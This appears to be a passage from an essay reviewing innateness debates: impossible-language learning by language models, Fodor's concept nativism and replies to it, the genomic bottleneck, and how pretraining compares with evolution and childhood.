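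The conflict with Kallini and colleagues may partly come from differences in training. Ziv and colleagues divided text into tokens differently and left out the usual gradual increase in the learning rate at the start. They acknowledge that such choices could change the results, but reasonably argue that a real preference for human languages shouldn't depend on them. However, their reported computing time implies only one run per dataset, which is too few to establish small differences. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), which also used single runs of GPT-2, shows how far results can diverge. Its final loss was 1.81 for reversed English and 0.83 for normal English.

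### Do larger models stop caring about word order?

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, trained models of different sizes on similar altered text. The table shows how much higher each model's perplexity was on the altered language than on its control:

| Alteration | GPT-2, 0.1 billion weights | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
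| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 91.8% | 33.6% | 39.3% |
| Fixed shuffle | 58.3% | 36.6% | 21.8% | 17.0% |
| Partly reversed | 9.9% | 6.9% | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| Marker four words after the verb | 32.9% | 13.2% | 2.2% | 1.2% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that larger models learn impossible languages nearly as well as natural ones, provided the alteration is reversible, which partly supports Chomsky. But the Llama and Qwen models had already trained on trillions of tokens of ordinary text. They could learn an altered language through its relation to languages they had already learned, which a child learning a first language can't do. The penalty also didn't fall steadily with size. For the fixed shuffle, it stayed at about 22% for Qwen models from 0.5 to 7 billion weights and fell only in the largest. To show that size itself matters, researchers would have to train large models on the altered languages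 from the start.

### Are the difficult languages merely complicated?

The dispute sharpened after Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald argued in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* that language models have biases that suit human language. Several researchers replied.

Bowers and Mitchell say that GPT-2 struggles only with languages that are random or complicated. Random shuffling leaves no word order to learn. The fixed shuffles in effect create a separate random language for each sentence length, so any learner would need longer to master them. But GPT-2 learns reversed English and several other impossible languages almost as easily as English, and they think this refutes the claim that the models learn as humans do. They consider the failures uninformative because the no-free-lunch theorem already implies that every learner does badly on something.

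Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, object that Kallini and colleagues found every altered version harder than English. Both descriptions of the results are fair, since the differences were consistent but often small. Bowers and Mitchell are right about random shuffling, but complexity doesn't fully explain the other results, because in the interleaved languages the same strings took longer to learn when they were further apart. Which languages a model has difficulty learning is also informative, even if every model must have difficulty with some.

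Futrell and Mahowald accept that the models don't share all human biases, but argue that they don't need to. A model could be wrong as a complete theory of human learning and still help show which biases are useful. The experiments support this claim better than the stronger claim that the models learn language as children do.

### What human learners can do

Both sides compare the models with people, but there is little evidence about people. *Language Re-generation* (2026) points out that one of the few studies of a person learning an impossible language, by Neil Smith and Ianthi-Maria Tsimpli in 1993, had a single participant. Exposing children only to an impossible language would be unethical.

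The main disagreement is about a 2003 experiment in which Mariacristina Musso and colleagues taught people real rules of a foreign language and invented rules based on word positions. In *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025), Bolhuis, Moro (one of the original experimenters) and colleagues cite it as evidence that the human brain distinguishes possible from impossible languages, because a network that includes Broca's area, a region involved in language, responded differently to the invented rules. Futrell and Mahowald point out that participants learned the invented rules for Italian about as accurately and quickly as the real ones.

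These claims are compatible, since one is about brain activity and the other is about performance. Hunter suggests that people might learn a simple counting rule with mental abilities other than those for language, which would explain both results. The participants already had a first language, so the experiment can't show what a child could acquire as a native language.

But the performance result weakens one common argument against the models. Learning an impossible rule as quickly as a real one can't disqualify GPT-2 as a model of human learners if the people in this experiment did the same. Critics could instead use the brain scans to argue that a model must process the two kinds of rule differently. GPT-2 handled Kallini and colleagues' counting rule much as it handled the control, but each of those models learned only one version of English. A closer comparison would teach the same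 model a real rule and an impossible one, then test whether the two rules depend on different parts of the network.

### What can be learned, from how much data, and how

People in this debate often conflate what a learner can learn, how much data it needs and which mechanism it uses. Evidence about one doesn't necessarily settle the others.

The success of large language models shows that a system can learn fluent language without a built-in grammar. Futrell and Mahowald take this to mean that useful biases can be soft and also help with tasks other than language. They allow that humans may have innate biases, and that some could be specific to language. But the models are counterexamples to the claim that every learner needs a hard linguistic bias. To find out which languages a particular design favours, researchers need matched pairs like Hunter's, in many languages, with enough training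 runs to measure small differences.

The argument from limited evidence is about what can be learned from the language a child hears. Bowers and Mitchell say that language models need many orders of magnitude more data than children. A system that learns from trillions of words could lack the bias that lets a child learn from far fewer. The relevant test is to train models on records of what children hear up to a given age and check whether they learn the constructions children know by then. If a general-purpose model succeeded, the argument for a specifically linguistic bias would be much weaker.

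A model's failure would be harder to interpret, because children also see what people are talking about and take part in conversations. Researchers would then have to add one candidate bias at a time and measure how much less data the model needs. Bowers and Mitchell report that the attempt to distil a prior over languages into a network did not greatly reduce the data it needed, but that attempt tested only one prior and one way of building it in.

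Even a model that learned from the same amount of data as a child might work differently. Bolhuis and colleagues argue that language models only analyse strings of words, whereas the human mind builds hierarchical structures. Futrell and Mahowald reply that a system trained on strings can still represent hierarchy, just as children learn grammar from a stream of sound. They are right that this is possible, since Ahuja and colleagues' experiments with English questions show that transformers can learn a rule based on phrase structure.

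Bolhuis and colleagues make a stronger point that children, as they develop, pass through stages in which they use structures that the adults around them don't use, and that language models show nothing similar. If a model made the same unusual errors as children, in the same order, that would be much better evidence of a shared mechanism than a similar final score.

In *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, Kallini and Potts (2025) propose testing such ideas by changing the models. For example, transformers can remember long texts almost perfectly, which people can't do. Researchers could limit that memory and see whether impossible languages then become harder for the models. Kallini and Potts stress that the results would be evidence about people only if researchers also stated how the model's memory corresponds to human memory. That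 correspondence would need its own evidence, for instance that the memory limit that best separates real from impossible languages also predicts which sentences people find hard to understand.

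## How do innate human concepts differ from what is built into machines?

Most arguments about innateness concern one kind of knowledge, such as objects or grammar. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued much more generally that people can't learn any fundamentally new concept, so nearly all the concepts they have words for, including CARBURETTOR, must be innate. Few people accept this conclusion, but the argument also applies to machines, and one reply to it offers a way to measure how much a learner starts with.

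### Fodor's argument

Fodor revised the argument several times between 1975 and 2008. Joshua Rule and Steven Piantadosi discuss three versions in *The end of radical concept nativism*. The most influential, from 1981, goes roughly like this:

1. People learn a concept by forming hypotheses about what it applies to and testing them against experience.
2. To form the right hypothesis, a learner must already be able to represent what the concept means.
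3. A primitive concept has no simpler concepts as parts, so a learner can represent its meaning only by using that concept.
4. A learner must therefore have a primitive concept before testing any hypothesis about it, and so can't learn it.
5. Nearly all concepts that a single word expresses are primitive, because attempts to define them in simpler terms have failed.
6. People therefore haven't learned most of the concepts they have words for.

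Suppose an experimenter calls some objects "daxes", and a dax is anything small or red. A participant who already has the concepts SMALL, RED and OR can combine them into the right hypothesis and check it against the examples. A participant who had no concept of red and couldn't build one would never be able to test that hypothesis.

A concept that someone hasn't learned needn't be innate, just as the traits Phineas Gage acquired from his brain injury were neither learned nor innate. Fodor allowed that experience could trigger a concept without providing evidence for it, and he counted triggered concepts as innate in a sense. In 1981 he admitted that he wasn't convinced by his own conclusion. By 2008 he had dropped the fifth premise of his argument and argued that people can't learn even GREEN OR TRIANGULAR, because anyone who wonders whether daxes are green or triangular is already using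 that concept.

Rule and Piantadosi point out that the same reasoning applies to neural networks. The architecture determines which functions the weights could produce, and training only selects one of them. Similarly, a learner that can express all 256 rules for three binary inputs can do so before it sees any examples, so by Fodor's standard it never acquires a new rule.

In 1950, Alan Turing wrote that a learning machine seems paradoxical because learning changes its rules, yet fixed rules determine how it will respond to anything that happens to it. He answered that learning changes only rules of a more limited kind, which hold for a time.

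### How children learn to count

The psychologist Susan Carey argues that learners can acquire new primitives, and her main example is number. Children first memorise the list "one, two, three, four, five" as placeholders, without knowing what the words mean. They can also represent small sets of objects, and they gradually match the first few words to sets of the right size. They then notice that moving one word along the list goes with adding one object to the set. Extending this pattern gives them a meaning for "seven", which Carey says they couldn't represent before. She calls this process Quinian bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. Quine.

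The philosopher Georges Rey replied that a child who can draw this analogy must already be able to express the natural numbers. On his view, bootstrapping makes a concept available for use but doesn't add to what the child could in principle represent. Carey answered that "possessing" a concept in this sense is "unproblematic, but empty", since even the most committed empiricist agrees that children have the potential to develop the concepts they later acquire.

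Carey is right that Rey's sense of possession doesn't distinguish a two-year-old from a mathematician. But she doesn't specify which analogies a child can consider, and without that her account can't show that the number concepts are new in the sense Fodor meant.

### What a mind could express and what it has at hand

Rule and Piantadosi accept that learning doesn't increase what people can in principle express, but they deny that this makes learning impossible. They think human minds are Turing-universal, meaning that with unlimited time and memory they could carry out any computation. Some very simple systems have this property, such as Rule 110, a row of black and white squares that eight rules update repeatedly. If concepts are computations, a universal system can already express all of them, so learning a concept must be something other than expanding what the system can express.

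They also challenge Fodor's fifth premise. A text file is made of bits, not smaller text files. The concept CARBURETTOR might likewise be made of simple computations that aren't themselves concepts. If so, the failure to define it in words wouldn't show that it is primitive.

Real minds have limited memory, which makes new concepts possible in a stronger sense. Suppose a mind can combine at most five symbols at once, so it can't form a thought that needs six. If it learns to treat two groups of three symbols as single units, it can form the thought by combining those units. This process, called chunking, lets the mind express more within the same limits.

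To measure what a mind has at hand, Rule and Piantadosi define the degree to which a learner possesses a concept c as

T(c) − R(c),

where T(c) is the total information needed to specify the concept and R(c) is the information the learner still has to get from its environment. They illustrate this with word processors that can all display the text of *The Hobbit*, which contains about 587,000 bits.

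| Word processor | Bits the user must supply | Share the program possesses |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard only | 587,000 | almost 0% |
| One button for each of about 4,850 sentences | 52,400 | 91% |
| One button for each of 19 chapters | 57 | 99.99% |
| One button for the whole book | almost 0 | almost 100% |

(The figure for sentences is the number of bits needed to put them in order. Rule and Piantadosi give 36,316 because they used natural logarithms.) All four programs have a keyboard, so a user can type any text into any of them, but they differ greatly in how much of this text they already contain.

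The measure fits neural networks well. A network with random weights and a trained copy of it can express the same functions, but the trained copy needs much less further information to recognise a cat. A hard bias that excludes a concept makes R(c) infinite. A soft bias can make R(c) larger than T(c), which makes possession negative. Rule and Piantadosi suggest that a tendency to think in terms of Newtonian space and time might have this effect on the concept of relativity.

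Nobody can yet calculate T(c) for CARBURETTOR, and its value depends partly on the language used to describe the concept. The evidence for universality is also weaker than it looks. People can learn to reason about systems like Rule 110, but they usually need effort and often paper, and the processes that form everyday concepts may have a narrower range. Even so, treating concept possession as a matter of degree lets researchers investigate Fodor's puzzle by asking how much information a learner has about a concept before the relevant experience.

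### The case for a rich innate stock

A person can reject Fodor's argument and still believe that a great deal is innate. In *The Building Blocks of Thought*, Laurence and Margolis (2024) hold that people learn new concepts, but that many others are innate or come from learning mechanisms specialised for one subject. They present seven arguments for this, which together form an inference to the best explanation of the evidence.

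*Concepts, Core Knowledge, and the Rationalism-Empiricism Debate* (Margolis and Laurence, 2024) explains what the two philosophers mean by a rich innate stock. They use "acquisition base" for everything unlearned that a mind uses to acquire concepts. Empiricists mostly limit it to sensory and motor representations and general learning mechanisms. Spelke adds six core knowledge systems. Margolis and Laurence would add more, including biases in attention and memory, particular motivations, and representations of basic distinctions such as the one between events and individuals. They also think children need innate representations of exactly one, two and three to learn to count, so they may consider even Carey's starting point too limited.

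Spelke worries that too many innate concepts would make learning harder, because a learner would have too many combinations to consider. Ten concepts form 45 pairs, while a thousand form 499,500. Margolis and Laurence reply that a learner with only sensory concepts can also generate endless wrong hypotheses, and that adults manage with far more concepts than infants have. The comparison with adults isn't very persuasive, since adults have had years to learn which combinations are worth trying. But innate biases could lead infants to try some combinations before others, so Spelke's worry doesn't show that there are only six innate systems.

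Their most interesting argument is about the concept of possibility. They ask how a learner that can't represent what might have been could ever acquire that concept, or see the point of it. Language models can write about what might have happened, but they learn from text by people who already have the concept, so they don't show how an infant could acquire it. A system that had learned only by watching and acting in the world would be a better test.

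### Origin, timing and role in learning

Natural selection shaped the human genome without anyone choosing its contents. It favoured variants that helped people's ancestors survive and reproduce, which is why the philosopher Hilary Putnam objected that evolution couldn't have prepared anyone for concepts like PERCEPTRON (an early neural network). A machine's designer, by contrast, can reserve a variable for perceptrons or anything else that people can label. Designers can also build in a false assumption, but they can remove it themselves instead of waiting many generations for selection to do so.

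Innate traits don't have to be present at birth. Teeth develop later, and Margolis and Laurence say the same could be true of universal grammar. A child's brain matures while the child learns, so maturation and learning are hard to separate. Most artificial networks don't mature in this way, because their architecture stays the same throughout training.

Animals are often born with a way of learning something specific. The indigo bunting, a migratory bird, learns to navigate by watching the night sky. Buntings raised in a planetarium under an incorrect star map can be permanently disoriented. Carey counts what the bird learns as a new representation, while Rule and Piantadosi suggest that the bird may only be filling in the position of a star in a representation it already has. By their measure, the bird has most of the information before it sees any stars.

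Convolution also prepares a network to learn, but its bias is much more general because it doesn't depend on what a picture shows. A navigation system with everything built in except the position of north would be a closer counterpart to the bunting.

### How much can a genome specify?

The human genome has about three billion base pairs, each with four possibilities, so it can hold at most about six billion bits. According to a comment on *The heritability of human values*, the brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Even if the entire genome were used to specify the brain, it would hold at most about one bit for every 17,000 synapses.

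Picking out one neuron among ten billion takes about 33 bits, so listing 3,000 connections for each neuron would take about 10¹⁵ bits. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, also estimate that the cortex would need at least 10¹⁵ bits, which is 100,000 to a million times more than the genome could supply. They call this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. It doesn't affect the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons and a genome that could list all their connections more than a thousand times over.

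The human genome must therefore rely on rules for wiring the brain. A rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire a grid of any size, but it only produces a repeating pattern. It's harder to see how a short rule could encode something as specific as a rat's innate fear of the smell of foxes.

Shuvaev and colleagues used a small network (the g-network) to generate the weights of a large one (the p-network). They gave each unit in the p-network a binary label whose digits represent the presence or absence of molecules on a neuron's surface. The g-network takes the labels of two units and outputs the weight of the connection between them. Running it on every pair produces the whole p-network.

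They trained the two networks alternately. The p-network learned the task for a short time, and the g-network then learned to approximate the resulting weights. The g-network's approximations became the p-network's new starting weights, and the cycle began again. For handwritten digits, they repeated this 500 times. They then tested p-networks that had only the generated weights and no further training:

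| Task | Weights in p-network | Compression | Accuracy before learning | Accuracy with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on both tasks. When the researchers shuffled the weights generated for the digit task, accuracy fell to 10%, so the g-network had encoded the weights' arrangement as well as their overall size. In the video game BeamRider, initial performance remained excellent up to about 3,500-fold compression.

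These results make it plausible that a small genome could specify a particular skill. They don't show that the human genome does so on the necessary scale, because the highest compression was still far below the ratio for the human cortex. The digits may also be unusually easy to compress. In *Complex computation from developmental priors*, Barabási, Beynon and colleagues (2023) generated a network's weights from simulated gene activity that varied with each unit's position. The network got more than 80% of digits right with roughly 150 parameters, about 0.025% of the usual number. But an encoding based on random patterns did about as well at a similar size, so the result doesn't show that the biological rules were especially suitable.

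Shuvaev and colleagues had expected compression to help with learning as well. On the photographs, the compressed networks started at a higher level but then improved along the same curve as networks with random weights, which suggests that an innate ability can be useful at birth without improving later learning. Starting with digit weights slowed the learning of pictures of clothing. Compression helped somewhat with more general features. When the researchers generated only the first layer from the photograph task, a network learning to read house numbers reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 when they copied that layer directly.

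The genome limits how much can be innate in humans, but designers can copy all the weights of a trained model into a new one. At 16 bits per weight, a model the size of Steerling-8B contains about 128 billion bits, about 20 times as many as the human genome could hold.

Counting the bits in a genome gives only a rough limit on what an organism inherits. As Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome’s Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* (2026) explains, the genome is neither a blueprint nor an algorithm. It acts inside a living cell, which also comes from the parent.

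### Attaching motives to concepts that don't exist yet

Evolution also had to make people care about many things they learn about only after birth. Turner (2022), in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, argues that genes can't do this directly. For example, people learn the concept of death, and it probably won't end up in a predictable place in the brain. An innate circuit that made people afraid whenever they thought about death would have to be connected to the right neurons, and the genome can't specify which ones those are.

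Genes can use the senses because nerve cells in the retina are in predictable places. A genome could connect them to a detector for cute faces that produces a feeling of reward. Turner considers whether concepts might also develop in predictable places, but notes that the brains of people born blind are organised very differently. A circuit wired to the usual location of the concept of a person would miss it in them. He put the chance that the genome can access several such mental events at under 4%, later raised it to about 8% and then lowered it to 3%.

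*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2026) divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts out random and builds a person's understanding of the world. The steering subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that the genes specify. The learned part is like a huge database without labels, so nothing in the innate circuits indicates which entry means "my friend is sad". Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, tries to explain how people come to have social motives despite this problem.

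Innate circuits can rely on crude cues instead of concepts. One might react to anything small that scuttles, without any concept of a spider. The learning subsystem then learns to predict the reaction, and its concept of spiders becomes linked to fear. After that, the word "spider" may be enough to cause alarm. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes a related proposal that evolution gave the brain many specific cost functions, which train different parts of the cortex. In machine-learning terms, these are objectives, so the innate contribution is a soft bias towards learning certain things.

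A reply to Turner's essay argues that such cues could also determine which learned circuit takes over a role, as in imprinting. The chicks that became attached to a virtual object on a screen fit this account, because chicks with a detailed innate concept of a mother hen should have rejected it.

This reply gets some support from the absorption that Cloud and colleagues found with gradient routing, where the number they reserved for California also came to represent related places. An innate detector might similarly reserve a place for a concept before the brain has learned it. Nobody has shown that brains do this, but the possibility makes an estimate of 3% seem too confident.

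*The heritability of human values* uses behaviour genetics to criticise Turner's broader theory of values. But evidence that people's values differ partly because of their genes wouldn't refute his argument about concepts. Genes could produce such differences by changing the strength of simple rewards, without identifying any learned concept.

Unlike evolution, designers can wait until a model has learned a concept and then look for it. For example, they can use a probe to find a direction in the model's activations that represents death, test it by swapping values, and then attach a label, reward or penalty to it. They can also repeat the test as often as they like, which nobody can do with a child's brain.

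Such labels can be wrong in all the ways an audit is meant to detect. Attaching a penalty adds another risk: as the model continues to train, it may learn to represent the same information elsewhere, and the designers would then have to repeat the search.

### Is pretraining more like evolution or childhood?

People often compare pretraining, the long main training of a language model, to evolution or to childhood. Each comparison is partly right:

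| | Evolution | Pretraining | Childhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | the genes in a population | one network's weights | the connections in one brain |
| What guides the changes | survival and reproduction | the error in each prediction | prediction, innate drives and other people |
| Starting point | earlier genomes | usually random weights | circuits that develop partly under genetic control |
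| What the next learner can receive | a genome | all the weights | speech, writing and example |

The comparison with evolution works when a company adapts a pretrained model to a new task, because the model's earlier abilities are then like those an animal has at birth. *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* points out that empiricists could have described innate knowledge as the product of "ancestral experience", which would make evolution a kind of learning by the species.

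Evolution can pass on knowledge only through the genome, whereas pretraining passes on every weight. A pretrained model can therefore start its next stage of training with facts that no baby is born knowing, such as the former currency of France. Feedback from natural selection is also much less detailed. An animal's death doesn't indicate which of its genes to change, while a training step calculates a separate correction for every weight.

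Childhood is a better comparison in one respect, because pretraining, like childhood, changes the connections within a single learner as it gains experience. But a child starts with innate drives and reactions, whereas a language model usually starts with random weights. The child can also choose what to look at and find out what happens when it drops a cup. During ordinary pretraining, a model only predicts text that people have written, already divided into words for adult concepts.

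Shuvaev and colleagues separate evolution and learning into two nested loops. The inner loop is learning within one lifetime, and the outer loop changes the genome between lifetimes. On this view, pretraining belongs in the inner loop. The closest equivalent to the outer loop is AI developers training many models, comparing the results and keeping the architectures and settings that worked. If each new model starts from random weights, only the design passes from one to the next, which takes up far less space than the weights.

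This comparison also has limits, because developers can reason about why a design failed and can abandon the separation at any time by copying the weights. Similarly, in the genomic bottleneck model, what each p-network learns goes directly into the next version of the g-network, as if children inherited what their parents had learned. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this is biologically unrealistic, but expect the overall effect to resemble natural selection's.
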